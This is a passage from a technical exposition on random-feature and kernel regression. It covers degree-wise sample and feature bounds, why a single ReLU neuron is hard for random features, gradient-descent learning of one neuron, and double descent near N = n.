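| 1,000 | 1,001 | 501,501 | 167,668,501 | about 42 billion |

On the sphere there are slightly fewer independent functions, because the squares of the coordinates add up to d. At d = 1,000, a model with ten million features is still a quadratic regression.

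With unlimited features, the number of samples n replaces the number of features N in the lower bound. Kernel regression predicts with a sum of terms a_j h(⟨x_j, x⟩/d), where h is the kernel written as a function of the scaled inner product. This sum is itself a random-feature model with nonlinearity h. Its random weights are the n training inputs, which are uniform on a sphere like the original weights. So no kernel method of this type can learn components of degree above ℓ with fewer than about d^(ℓ+1) samples. For x_1³ − 3x_1, a function of one coordinate, such a method does no better than a constant until n is close to d³. Kernel ridge regression with a small penalty achieves the bound. The bound also applies to the kernels of infinitely wide, fully connected deep networks under lazy training, because those kernels are rotationally symmetric too.

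### Where the steps come from

The steps follow from the kernel's eigenvalues, which fall by a factor of about d with each degree. The roughly d^k/k! eigenfunctions of degree k share one eigenvalue, ξ_k. It can't be much larger than d^(−k), because the eigenvalues, counted with multiplicity, sum to the average squared size of a feature, which stays bounded as d grows. Ghorbani and colleagues show that ξ_k is E[σ(G)He_k(G)]²·d^(−k), up to smaller terms.

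Now suppose n lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), and we split the n × n matrix of similarities between training inputs into low-degree and high-degree parts. The part from degrees above ℓ has a constant c on its diagonal, equal to the sum of all the eigenvalues for those degrees. Its other entries are tiny because two random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost perpendicular. With so few samples, the combined effect of these entries is negligible. The high-degree part is therefore nearly c times the identity matrix, so it acts in the formula like a ridge penalty of c, even when we set none.

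On the four corners, ridge regression with penalty 1 kept the fraction 4μ/(4μ + 1) of a pattern with eigenvalue μ. Here a component of degree k keeps roughly

nξ_k/(nξ_k + c + explicit penalty).

For d = 100, with ξ_k = d^(−k) and the two penalties adding up to 1, this gives:

| Samples n | Degree 1 kept | Degree 2 kept | Degree 3 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 91% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 91% | 9% |

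Each hundredfold increase in n raises the boundary by one degree. Because c remains when the explicit penalty goes to zero, a model that fits the training labels almost exactly, including their noise, reaches the same test error as one with a moderate penalty.

The same calculation explains the limit on N. The approximation error in the previous section depends on the N × N matrix G with entries E_x[ψ_iψ_j]. On the sphere, each entry depends only on the angle between w_i and w_j. G is therefore a kernel matrix whose data points are the N random weight vectors, and it also splits into a low-degree part and a multiple of the identity.

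### A quadratic target that random features miss

To test the theory at ordinary sizes, Ghorbani and colleagues fitted random-feature models to the function x_1² + … + x_{d/2}² − x_{d/2+1}² − … − x_d² for d = 20, 30, 50 and 100. They used shifted ReLU features and fitted the readout by least squares, taking the smallest-norm solution when several fitted equally well. They averaged the test error on 1,500 fresh inputs over ten runs and divided it by the error of a constant prediction. The random-feature model never did better than the constant prediction, and its error spiked where n was close to N.

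This target has no linear part, so a model stuck at degree 1 has nothing to fit. For d = 100 it belongs to a space of 5,049 independent, purely quadratic functions, and 1,000 random features capture on average at most 20% of it. Estimating the readout from a finite sample then adds its own error. (Tangent features, which come from small changes to the first-layer weights, did learn this target; a later section compares them with random features.)

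For contrast, Ghorbani and colleagues built two-layer networks for a harder target, the sum of x_i³ − 3x_i over all coordinates, with d = 30 and d = 50. Each hidden weight vector pointed along a randomly chosen coordinate axis and had a random Gaussian length, and they fitted only the readout, by least squares. The error fell well below that of the constant prediction, even though the hidden weights were untrained. The target is a sum of functions of single coordinates, and each unit depended on a single coordinate, so a few units per coordinate, or order d units in total, can fit it. A network whose weights had no preferred direction would need order d³ units. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that they tailored the weight distribution to the target, which a method with features fixed in advance can't do.

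### When N and n are both finite

In practice the number of features N and the number of samples n are both finite. Ghorbani and colleagues conjectured that the smaller of the two determines the degree the model can fit, and Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021) proved it in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*. When one number exceeds the other by a factor of at least some power of d, the model fits the part of the target up to the degree that the smaller number allows. The theorem holds even with no explicit penalty, and for inputs made of random bits as well as inputs on a sphere. Somewhat more than d^k features and somewhat more than d^k samples are therefore enough to learn a product of k bits if σ is suitable, so the counting bound has the right order in d. The rule R(n, N) ≈ max{R(n, ∞), R(∞, N)} from the first section summarises the result.

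The proof uses a large gap between the eigenvalues of neighbouring degrees. Mei and colleagues expect that without this gap the steps would be less sharp, mainly for targets with large components near the boundary.

Their simulation used d = 50 and a degree-4 polynomial target that depended on one direction of the input. The linear and quadratic parts each made up 40% of the target's squared norm, and the cubic and quartic parts 10% each. In theory, the error is 60% of the squared norm for a model that fits up to degree 1, 20% at degree 2, 10% at degree 3 and zero at degree 4. The error, averaged over ten runs, was symmetric in N and n and peaked along N = n. Even with N and n both near d³ = 125,000, it was clearly above zero, as expected, because fitting the quartic part requires both to be well above d⁴, or about six million.

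The theorem doesn't cover the boundaries, where n or N is of exactly the order of d^ℓ, or the case where N and n are of the same order. Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime*, covered these cases for the sphere, assuming that the high-degree coefficients of the target are random. They conjecture that the result holds for any fixed target. The error doesn't always fall smoothly at the boundaries. With unlimited features, it can peak at n = d^ℓ/ℓ!, which is about 100, 5,000 and 167,000 samples for d = 100 and ℓ = 1, 2 and 3. The peaks come from the large groups of eigenfunctions that share one eigenvalue, and their height depends on the penalty and the noise. The section on test error covers the separate peak at N = n.

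The same pattern appears when the inputs have independent Gaussian coordinates instead of lying on a sphere. *Random features and polynomial rules* (Aguirre-López, Franz and Pastore, 2025) studied classification with labels equal to the sign of a random polynomial that was half linear and half quadratic. It used d = 30, which was evidently large enough for the steps to be visible. With N = 10,000, the test error dropped around n = d = 30 and again around n = d²/2 = 450, then peaked near n = 10,000. With n fixed at 10,000 and N increasing, the error followed the theoretical curve for degree 1, then degree 2, then degree 3. The theoretical curves came from the replica method of statistical physics, which is not a rigorous proof, but they matched simulations over several orders of magnitude.

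### Data concentrated in a few directions

All of these counts assume that the inputs spread evenly over all d directions, which real data rarely do. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, analysed inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. A signal subspace of dimension d_0 has variance r² per coordinate, the remaining directions have variance 1, and the target depends only on the signal coordinates. The weights still have no preferred direction. In both degree limits, the one on N and the one on n, the input dimension d then gives way to

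d_eff = max(d_0, d/r²).

The eigenvalues and the counting bound together explain the formula. When the signal doesn't dominate the total variance, one signal coordinate accounts for a fraction r²/d of the squared length of an input, instead of 1/d. A degree-k polynomial in the signal coordinates therefore has an eigenvalue of order (r²/d)^k, so learning it takes about (d/r²)^k samples. However large r is, there are about d_0^k linearly independent polynomials of this kind, and the counting bound requires at least that many samples. The number of samples needed is therefore about the larger of (d/r²)^k and d_0^k.

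Ghorbani and colleagues ran simulations with d = 1,024 and d_0 = 16. For these values the formula gives:

| Signal variance r² | d_eff | d_eff² | d_eff⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | about 1 million | about 10¹² |
| 8 | 128 | 16,384 | about 270 million |
| 64 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 |
| 512 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 |

Beyond r² = 64, more signal variance makes no difference, because the model already behaves as if it received only the 16 signal coordinates. The simulations used a degree-4 polynomial target and n of about a million. The random-feature model's error depended strongly on r², but the curves for different r² nearly coincided when plotted against log N/log d_eff. Trained networks had lower error, and it changed much less with r².

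Concentrating the data's variance in some directions helps only if the target depends on those directions. If it depends on the low-variance directions, the eigenvalues stay near d^(−k), and the number of features and samples needed doesn't fall.

Images appear to satisfy this condition, since their variance and their labels depend mostly on coarse, low-frequency patterns. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of clothing with 784 pixels each. They compared a trained two-layer network, a random-feature model with 321,126 features to match the network's number of parameters, and several kernel methods. On the original images, these all reached similar accuracy, and a linear fit did worse. For inputs without structure, 60,000 samples would be too few to go far beyond a linear fit, because 784 variables have 308,505 monomials of degree at most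 2. The effective dimension of the images must therefore be well below 784. When Ghorbani and colleagues added high-frequency noise to the images, which spreads the variance over more directions, the random-feature and kernel methods lost accuracy much faster than the trained network.

The agreement is only qualitative. The model puts the signal in a linear subspace, but Ghorbani and colleagues expect the low-dimensional structure of real images to be nonlinear.

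### Features with built-in symmetry

The count also falls if we know a symmetry of the target and build it into the features. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models*, take targets that don't change when we shift the input cyclically, as the label of an image often doesn't when the object moves. They replace each random feature by its average over all d shifts of the input,

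(1/d)·[σ(⟨w, x⟩) + σ(⟨w, shift_1 x⟩) + … + σ(⟨w, shift_{d−1} x⟩)].

Random features can convolve the input with a random filter and then average over all positions, as in a simple convolutional network. To fit a shift-invariant polynomial of degree ℓ, such features need N and n only somewhat larger than d^(ℓ−1), instead of d^ℓ.

Averaging features over shifts helps because there are fewer independent shift-invariant polynomials to learn. On 30 bits there are 4,060 products of three bits, but a shift-invariant target must give the same coefficient to all shifted copies of a product. That leaves 136 independent sums, such as x1x2x3 + x2x3x4 + … + x30x1x2, and with 1,000 shift-averaged features the counting bound no longer rules out learning any of them. For products of five bits, the count falls from 142,506 to 4,751, so 1,000 shift-averaged features could capture up to 21% of a shift-invariant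 target on average, compared with 0.7% for 1,000 ordinary features.

For other symmetries, Mei and colleagues measure the saving by how far the symmetry reduces the number of polynomials. The number of transformations can be a poor guide. For example, a signal made of d frequencies can shift by any real distance, which gives infinitely many transformations, yet the saving is again a factor of d. Their filters cover the whole input, so the result doesn't include any gain from the small windows used in practical convolutional networks.

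Data augmentation, which adds all the shifted copies of each training input with the same label, gives exactly the same predictor as the shift-averaged kernel, so it reduces the number of samples needed by the same amount. Fitting an ordinary kernel model and then averaging its predictions over all shifts does not reduce that number significantly. The difference comes from the implicit penalty c. Averaging the kernel leaves the eigenvalues of shift-invariant functions unchanged, but it divides the diagonal of the high-degree part by about d, since an input is nearly perpendicular to most of its own shifts. The penalty therefore falls from c to about c/d, and a component of degree k needs only about d^(k−1) samples to outweigh it. If we average only the predictions, the model is still fitted with the full penalty c, which shrinks the component almost to zero before the averaging.

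## Why is a single neuron hard for random features?

A single ReLU neuron, max(0, ⟨w⋆, x⟩ + b⋆), is about the simplest target for a neural network, because one hidden unit fits it exactly. It is hard for random features because its kink gives it polynomial components of arbitrarily high degree, and fitting each further degree takes roughly d times as many features. In the same paper as the linear example, Yehudai and Shamir proved that approximating some neurons requires either a number of features exponential in d or readout weights that are exponentially large in d.

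### The theorem

The inputs are standard Gaussian and the labels have no noise. Draw a matrix W with k rows, each independent and uniform on the unit sphere, and use features of the form f_i(Wx). Here f_1, …, f_N can be any functions of k variables, as long as they don't depend on the target and the root-mean-square value of each feature is at most exp(c′d). Theorem 4.1 concerns all dimensions d above some constant. For each of them there is a bias b⋆, at most 6d⁴ + 1 in size, such that for every weight vector w⋆ of length d³ the following holds with probability at least 1 − exp(−cd) over W. Any readout with

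E_x[(a_1f_1(Wx) + … + a_Nf_N(Wx) − max(0, ⟨w⋆, x⟩ + b⋆))²] ≤ 1/50

must satisfy

N · max_i |a_i| ≥ exp(cd)/(200d⁴).

The constants c and c′ don't depend on d, so either the number of features N or the size of some coefficient must be exponentially large in d.

The ordinary features σ(⟨w_i, x⟩) have this form, and so do the last hidden units of a random network of any depth, provided its first layer is a random linear map of this kind, so extra random layers don't help. Theorem 4.2 drops the matrix W and allows features from any distribution over functions, with the same limit on their size. The bound on N · max|a_i| stays the same, but the theorem guarantees only that some w⋆ of length d³ is hard. It also covers kernel methods, with n in place of N.

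### How the proof works

Yehudai and Shamir prove indirectly that a single ReLU neuron can be hard for random features. They combine many ReLU neurons into a wave, prove that no readout with moderate coefficients fits the wave, and deduce that such readouts must also fail on at least one of the neurons.

The wave is

ψ(t) = max(0, t + A) − 2max(0, t + A − 2) + 2max(0, t + A − 4) − … − 2max(0, t − A) − 1,

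with A = 6d² + 1. Each term reverses the slope, so ψ zigzags between −1 and 1 with period 4 as t goes from −A to A. The target is ψ(⟨w, x⟩), where w has length d. For Gaussian inputs, ⟨w, x⟩ has standard deviation d, so it runs through many periods but almost never leaves the interval.

Two such waves in different directions are almost uncorrelated. At d = 100, their correlation is about 0.02 if the directions differ by one degree, and below 10⁻¹⁶⁰ if they differ by ten. A 100-dimensional space contains more than 10⁷⁵ directions that are all at least ten degrees apart, even counting opposite directions as the same. By the counting bound, a function fixed in advance can't correlate noticeably with more than a few of these waves. Yehudai and Shamir use a version for general d, in which the average of (E_x[f(x)ψ(⟨w, x⟩)])² over all directions of w is at most 20 · E_x[f(x)²] · exp(−cd) for any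 function f.

Now take N features. For most directions, every feature has a correlation of at most exp(−c″d) with the wave, for some constant c″. Expanding the square gives

E_x[(Σ a_if_i − ψ)²] ≥ E_x[ψ²] − 2N · max|a_i| · exp(−c″d).

Since E_x[ψ²] is about 1/3, the error can't become small unless N · max|a_i| is exponentially large. Because each feature's correlation is tiny, the readout needs exponentially many features or huge coefficients.

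The wave is a weighted sum of a constant and about 6d² neurons with the same weight vector w and biases spaced 2 apart. The neurons' coefficients have absolute value at most 2. If readouts on the same features fitted each neuron with root-mean-square error δ, their sum, weighted by the same coefficients, would fit the wave with error at most about 12d²δ. The wave's root-mean-square value is 0.58, so the error on at least one neuron must be of order 1/d² or more. Multiplying that neuron by d² raises the error to a constant and the length of the weight vector from d to d³.

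So far we have found one hard direction by averaging. The rows of W have no preferred direction, so by the rotation argument from the previous section all directions are equally hard. An arbitrary feature distribution may favour some directions, so Theorem 4.2 can't include this step.

### Why polynomials are no counterexample

The same paper also proves a positive theorem that may seem to conflict with this one. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses one random example per step, can train a wide two-layer network to do nearly as well as the best polynomial of degree k with bounded coefficients. In the proof, the first layer barely moves, and the network does at least as well as a readout on its initial random features. The required width scales as (12d)^(12k²), which is polynomial in d for fixed k but grows very fast with k.

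Approximating a neuron with large weights takes a polynomial of very high degree. On the interval from −R to R, the best degree-k polynomial approximation to max(0, t) has a maximum error of about 0.14R/k. With inputs in the unit ball and weights of length d³, R is d³, so constant accuracy requires a degree of order d³. The width in the positive theorem is then far more than exponential in d.

### How accurate the fit has to be

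At d = 100, the hard neuron's weight vector has length one million. With zero bias, the neuron's output would have a root-mean-square value of about 700,000. The theorem applies only to readouts with a root-mean-square error below 0.14, so their mean squared error would have to be less than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the neuron's mean square output.

Yehudai and Shamir note that one can trade weight size for accuracy. Because max(0, ct) = c · max(0, t) for c > 0, dividing the neuron's weights and bias by c also divides the error by c. For weights of length 1, their bound applies only once the root-mean-square error is below 1/(50d³), or 2 × 10⁻⁸ at d = 100. The error matters only relative to the size of the weights, and the theorem requires a smaller relative error as d grows.

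At ordinary accuracy the picture is much milder. Under the degree limit from the previous section, about d^ℓ/ℓ! features fit the part of the neuron up to degree ℓ and miss the rest. The Hermite coefficients of the ReLU give the size of that rest as a share of the neuron's mean square:

| Highest degree fitted | Features needed at d = 100, roughly | Share missed, zero bias | Share missed, neuron active beyond two standard deviations |
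|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 18% | 90% |
| 2 | 5,000 | 2.3% | 65% |
| 3 | 180,000 | 2.3% | 31% |
| 4 | 4.6 million | 0.9% | 12% |

A few thousand random features fit a zero-bias neuron quite well. A neuron that responds to only the top 2.3% of inputs along its direction is much harder to fit, because more of its mean square is in high-degree components.

Reaching a small enough error does take exponentially many random features, even when the neuron has no bias. If the weight vectors of two zero-bias neurons meet at angle θ, their degree-k parts have correlation cos^k θ. For random directions in 100 dimensions, the average of cos¹⁰⁰ θ is 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. A fixed function therefore captures on average at most that share of a neuron's part of degree 100 or more, which makes up 0.009% of the neuron's mean square. Fewer than 3 × 10²⁹ random features with no preferred direction miss at least half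 of that part. At d = 100, a few million random features can bring the relative error to about 1%, but no feasible number brings it to 0.004%.

As in the previous section, a smaller effective dimension replaces d if the data and the target both concentrate in a few directions.

### Removing the limit on the coefficients

Theorem 4.1 leaves open whether a moderate number of features with huge coefficients could fit the neuron. Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that they could not, and Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020) proved it in *Approximate is Good Enough*. For Gaussian inputs and any distribution over feature maps, some neuron with weights of length up to order d³ has an average squared error of nearly ½ unless N is exponential in d, whatever the coefficients. Their proof applies the counting bound to exponentially many nearly uncorrelated waves instead of adding up the correlations feature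 by feature, so the result does not depend on the size of the coefficients. By the same bound, a kernel method needs exponentially many samples, even if its kernel is random.

Kamath and colleagues also fix two problems in the original proof. Its algebra establishes the bound for a root-mean-square error of 1/50 (a squared error of 1/2,500), and the bias of the hard neuron may depend on the draw of the features. They avoid the second problem by averaging the error over draws.

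Their result is for squared error. They show that a comparably strong bound on classification error, for any explicit class of targets, would also prove that certain two-layer threshold circuits must be very large, a problem that had long been open. Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, prove a lower bound for classifiers, but it uses the hinge loss, which also penalises correct answers with a small margin, and it requires a limit on the coefficients.

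There are also upper bounds. *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs* covers inputs uniform on the cube [−1, 1]^d and every target whose slope is at most L. The number of random ReLU units needed for a root-mean-square error of ε is at most

exp(O(min{(L/ε)² log(dε²/L² + 2), d log(L²/(ε²d) + 2)})),

and some targets need that many, up to the constant in the exponent. If L/ε stays fixed as d grows, this number is polynomial in d, so polynomially many random ReLU units can fit any neuron with weights of length 1 to a fixed accuracy. The power of d grows roughly as (L/ε)², which is a steep price for precision. For a neuron with weights of length d³ and a moderate bias, the bound is exp(O(d log d)), not much worse than the exponential lower bound for Gaussian inputs.

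A sine wave is a single hidden unit with a sine activation, and some sine waves are hard for random features to fit. One example is sin(π(x1 + … + x_ℓ)) with ℓ ≤ d/2. A 50% chance of fitting it to within a quarter of its root-mean-square size requires at least (d choose ℓ)/4 random ReLU units. At d = 100, that is about 19 million units for ℓ = 5, where the weight vector has length only 7, and about 7 × 10²⁴ for ℓ = 30. So a neuron with an oscillating activation can be hard to fit even without very large weights.

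### Learning the neuron by gradient descent

A trainable neuron avoids these costs because the labels reveal the direction of w⋆. For Gaussian inputs,

E_x[y · x] = P(⟨w⋆, x⟩ + b⋆ > 0) · w⋆,

so the average of the inputs, weighted by their labels, points exactly along w⋆. With zero bias, 20,000 samples in 100 dimensions are enough to estimate w⋆ this way with a relative squared error of about 1%. As *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods* (2020) points out for neurons without a bias, the first gradient step from zero weights goes in this direction, provided we set the slope of the ReLU at zero to a positive number.

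The hardness proof uses neurons with many different biases, but the early guarantees for gradient descent covered only neurons without a bias. *Learning a Single Neuron with Bias Using Gradient Descent* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) extends the guarantees to neurons with a bias and shows that the bias makes training less reliable. If the starting weights and the bias are all drawn uniformly from [−1, 1], and the inputs lie in a ball of radius much smaller than 1/√d, then with probability close to ½ the bias is so negative that the neuron outputs zero on every input. The gradient is then zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights.

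Starting with zero bias doesn't always help. If the target is active only in a thin cap at the edge of the ball, then in almost half of all random initializations the learned neuron and the target are never active on the same input. The gradient then contains no information about the target's direction. For inputs uniform on the ball this hardly matters, because the target is zero almost everywhere, so predicting zero is nearly right. But if half of the inputs fall in the cap, the remaining error can be arbitrarily large.

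Vardi and colleagues also proved that training succeeds under fairly mild conditions. If the starting neuron has a lower expected loss than predicting zero everywhere, gradient descent on that loss with small enough steps converges to the target, and the distance to the target shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step. At every other point where training could stall, the neuron outputs zero on all inputs. A run can't reach such a point if its loss starts below that of predicting zero and never rises. A small random weight vector with zero bias meets the starting condition as long as its angle with w⋆ is at most 135 degrees. At d = 100, fewer than one draw in 10¹⁵ has a larger angle.

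The theorem requires bounded inputs with enough spread in every direction and a target bias that isn't too negative. For Gaussian inputs, a target whose bias is too negative is active so rarely that predicting zero is already accurate. The guaranteed number of steps is polynomial in d, but the exponent is about 22 if the norm of the inputs grows as √d, so it isn't a useful estimate of real training times.

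Frei, Cao and Gu (2020), in *Agnostic Learning of a Single Neuron with Gradient Descent*, allow labels that are noisy or don't come from a neuron. They also need a condition on the spread of the inputs, because the ReLU's gradient can otherwise vanish over a large region. *Agnostic Learning of General ReLU Activation Using Gradient Descent* (2022) extends the analysis to neurons with a bias.

Any large advantage of this kind requires conditions on the inputs. In *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, Karchmer and Malach (2025) consider a class of targets with values 1 and −1. They suppose that a model with p parameters learns every target in the class, under every input distribution, in T steps of mini-batch gradient descent with gradients of limited precision. Then, for any probability distribution over the targets, a number of random features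 polynomial in T, p and the inverse of the precision is enough to approximate 99% of them. The features may depend on the class but not on the particular target. So if random features fail on most targets in a class, gradient descent must fail on some of them for at least some input distributions. The theorem doesn't cover the real-valued ReLU neuron, but gradient descent's success on that neuron also depends on the inputs.

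### Theories with nearly frozen features

Many convergence proofs for wide networks rely on lazy training, which they ensure by assuming enough neurons and a limited number of steps. Yehudai and Shamir describe two versions. In the first, the readout is fixed and only the first layer is trained. Few ReLU units then switch between active and inactive on the data, so the network stays close to a linear model on features that equal x_j when ⟨w_i, x⟩ ≥ 0 and zero otherwise, with w_i at its starting value. In the second, all the layers are trained, but the steps are so small that the network stays close to a readout on σ(⟨w_i, x⟩). Theorem 4.2 applies to the features in both versions, so these proofs can guarantee success only on targets that random features can fit, which excludes a neuron with large weights.

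Yehudai and Shamir's conclusion that frozen features can't explain why training a single neuron works is right for high accuracy but too strong for rough fits. At d = 100, about 5,000 frozen features fit a zero-bias neuron with 2.3% error, and a theory built on frozen features can explain a fit that good with polynomially many of them. Reducing the error to 0.9% takes 4.6 million frozen features, while a trained neuron only needs more steps and keeps the same 101 parameters. The theory can't explain how the error keeps falling while the width stays fixed.

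## How does test error change as features are added?

The rule R(n, N) ≈ max{R(n, ∞), R(∞, N)} does not cover the case where N and n are close, which is where double descent occurs. Mei and Montanari derived an exact formula for the error in this case by letting N, n and d grow together, with the ratios ψ1 = N/d and ψ2 = n/d fixed.

### The formula

The inputs are uniform on a sphere of radius √d and the weights are uniform on the unit sphere. The target is a constant plus a linear part with variance F_1² and a nonlinear part with variance F_*². Mei and Montanari take the nonlinear part to be a random function with no preferred direction. The labels also carry noise with variance τ². With G a standard Gaussian, the activation σ enters through three numbers:

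μ0 = E[σ(G)], μ1 = E[Gσ(G)], μ*² = E[σ(G)²] − μ0² − μ1².

μ0, μ1 and μ* are the sizes of the constant, linear and nonlinear parts of the activation function σ. The theorem requires all three to be nonzero, and σ and its derivative to grow at most exponentially. The ratio ζ = μ1/μ* is the size of the linear part relative to the nonlinear part. For ReLU, μ0 = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, μ1 = 0.5 and μ*² = 1/4 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.091, so ζ² = π/(π − 2) ≈ 2.75.

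As d grows, the test error converges to

R = F_1²·B + (F_*² + τ²)·V + F_*².

B is the bias factor and V the variance factor. Both depend only on ζ, ψ1, ψ2 and the penalty. To find them, we solve two equations for two unknowns, ν1 and ν2:

ν1 = ψ1 / (−ξ − ν2 − ζ²ν2/(1 − ζ²ν1ν2)),

ν2 = ψ2 / (−ξ − ν1 − ζ²ν1/(1 − ζ²ν1ν2)).

Here ξ = i√(λ/(dμ*²)), where i is the imaginary unit, and λ grows in proportion to d. The right solution is the one in which ν1 and ν2 are both positive multiples of i. As functions of ξ, they encode how the singular values of the feature matrix Φ are distributed. With χ = ν1ν2, which is a negative number, and q = ζ²χ, the two factors are

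B = ψ2(q − 1)(χq + ψ1)/T, V = S/T,

S = χ²(q − 1)³ + ψ1q²(q − 1) − q²(q + 1) + 2χq(q − 1),

T = ψ1ψ2(q − 1)³ − ψ2q²(q − 1) − S.

The test error depends on the singular vectors of Φ as well as its singular values. Mei and Montanari compute the error from a larger matrix of size N + n, which contains Φ, its transpose, and the inner products among the weights and among the inputs. They get every term from derivatives of this matrix's log-determinant.

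The theorem holds for a positive penalty that stays fixed, relative to d, as the dimensions grow, with the limit λ → 0 taken afterwards. In practice, people often take λ → 0 first, by computing the smallest-norm least-squares fit at a given N, n and d. Mei and Montanari conjecture, but don't prove, that both orders give the same error. Their simulations with a tiny penalty follow the formula closely.

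### An equivalent model with Gaussian features

The formula also describes a much simpler model. Replace the jth feature of each input x by

u_j = μ0 + μ1⟨w_j, x⟩ + μ*·g_j,

where the g_j are independent standard Gaussians, drawn afresh for every input. Each feature is now a linear function of x plus noise. Mei and Montanari show that ridge regression on the u_j, with a linear target, has the same limiting test error as ridge regression on the real features.

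Their heuristic explanation is that the nonlinear part of σ(⟨w_j, x⟩), divided by μ*, has mean 0 and variance 1, like g_j. The nonlinear parts of two different features have a correlation of order 1/d, so they behave almost as if they were independent.

The formula also treats the target's nonlinear part as label noise, adding F_*² to τ². F_*² appears once more as a separate term because the model never predicts that part. This agrees with the degree limit from the earlier section, which allows only a linear fit when N and n are of order d. To check that the nonlinear part acts like noise, Mei and Montanari compared three targets with d = 100 and n = 300: x_1 with label noise of variance 0.5, x_1 + (x_1² − 1)/2 without noise, and x_1 + x_1x_2/√2 without noise. The test errors were very close at every N, although the last two targets are deterministic, which the theorem doesn't cover.

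### The peak and the second descent

For ReLU features, n = 3d and a linear target with variance 1, the formula gives these test errors:

| N/n | No noise, λ → 0 | Noise variance 0.5, λ → 0 | Noise variance 0.5, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 1.63 | 6.13 | 0.43 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 0.41 |
| 1.1 | 1.48 | 6.64 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
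| 10 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| very large | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Near N = n, the fitted model's test error exceeds 1, the error of predicting zero everywhere. This peak occurs even without label noise, and the factors B and V both diverge at N = n. Mei and Montanari prove that, for every n/d, both fall steadily as N grows past n. The lowest error therefore comes from models with far more features than samples.

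In ordinary linear regression, test error also peaks when the number of parameters equals the number of samples, but only the variance diverges there. Bias grows beyond that point, so test error is usually lowest with fewer parameters than samples.

With the best λ at each N, the peak disappears and test error only falls as N grows. Mei and Montanari found this by evaluating their formula at many values of N and λ, and they expect it to hold in other models too.

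### Why the error peaks at N = n

Write s_i for the singular values of Φ, with left singular vectors l_i and right singular vectors r_i. The ridge readout is

â = Σ_i s_i/(s_i² + λ) · ⟨l_i, y⟩ · r_i.

At λ = 0 each factor is 1/s_i, so a tiny singular value greatly amplifies any label noise along its direction. The smallest singular value of an n × N matrix of independent standard Gaussians is about |√N − √n|, or of order 1/√n if N = n. For n = 1,000, the smallest singular value is about 13 at N = 2,000 and about 0.03 at N = 1,000. The nonlinear part of Φ behaves like μ* times such a matrix, so the smallest singular value of Φ also drops sharply near N = n.

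The Gaussian model explains why a peak remains without label noise. Below the threshold, split the target into the part that the best readout fits and a residual. Its variance is the approximation error, which we call A. The features and the residual are jointly Gaussian and uncorrelated, so the residual is independent of the features and acts exactly like label noise. Least squares with N Gaussian features and n samples adds N/(n − N) times the noise variance. For a linear target with variance 1 and λ → 0, the error for N < n is therefore

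R = A + (A + τ²)·N/(n − N),

where A is the positive solution of ζ²A² + (1 + ζ²(N/d − 1))A − 1 = 0. At N = 3d and with unlimited data, the ReLU readout would have an error of only 0.145. With n = 3d samples the error is infinite, because the fit amplifies a residual it can't represent.

Above the threshold, the readout fits every label exactly, and the extra features let it do so with small coefficients. Mei and Montanari computed N‖â‖²/d as a measure of the fitted model's complexity. This quantity rises until N = n and then falls, so above the threshold a model with more parameters is simpler by this measure.

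Liao, Couillet and Mahoney found the same peak on real data in *A random matrix analysis of random Fourier features*. Each random frequency gives two features, a cosine and a sine, so the peak lies where twice the number of frequencies equals n. They trained the model to distinguish 3s from 7s in MNIST handwritten digits, using 500 training images of 784 pixels. In the scaling used here, the test error peaked at the threshold for λ = 0.5 and fell smoothly for λ = 500. Their formula, which uses the actual training images and doesn't assume Gaussian data, matched both curves.

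In the same paper, the limiting kernel predicted the training error poorly, especially when there were fewer frequencies than samples. Even if every entry of K_N is close to the corresponding entry of K, the n² small errors together can still change the inverse substantially.

The peak affects only inputs that are new to the model. Liao and colleagues trained on 1,024 images with 1,024 features, exactly at the threshold, and tested on the same images with a small random perturbation added. The test error equaled the training error when the perturbation's squared length was below about λ/n, and above that it grew in proportion to the squared length.

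A positive λ removes the peak because the factor s/(s² + λ) never exceeds 1/(2√λ). Early stopping has a similar effect. Gradient flow run from zero weights for time t replaces 1/s with (1 − exp(−ts²))/s, which is at most 0.64√t, so small singular values raise test error only once t is large enough.

Bodin and Macris (2021), in *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents*, computed the test error throughout training in the proportional regime. At the threshold, the error falls to a minimum and then climbs to the peak, so early stopping helps there. Far above the threshold, it falls in two stages with a long plateau between them. For some parameter values, it also has a broad hump over time, as it sometimes does in trained networks. The derivation assumes that certain random quantities concentrate around their averages, and simulations agree with the result.

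*On the Double Descent of Random Features Models Trained with SGD* (Liu, Suykens and Cevher, 2021) covers stochastic gradient descent that uses each sample once and averages its iterates. The paper allows any data without heavy tails, but it only bounds the error, and it assumes the target has bounded norm in the features' function space. As N/n grows, the bound on the variance rises and then falls, and the bound on the bias only falls.

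### Which randomness causes the peak

That last result seems to contradict Mei and Montanari, who find that bias diverges at the threshold, but the two analyses average over different sources of randomness. Mei and Montanari average the prediction over the label noise alone, holding the training inputs and random weights fixed, and call the error of that average the bias. Their bias therefore includes any variation due to the inputs and weights.

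*Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020) averages over the weights, the inputs and the label noise, and splits the variance among these three sources. Some of the variance comes from one source alone, such as the part that remains when we average over the weights and the noise and let only the inputs vary. The rest comes from interactions, which arise only when two or more sources vary together. Under this decomposition, the bias falls steadily as the network gets wider, and the variance diverges at N = n even without label noise because of the interaction between the inputs and the weights.

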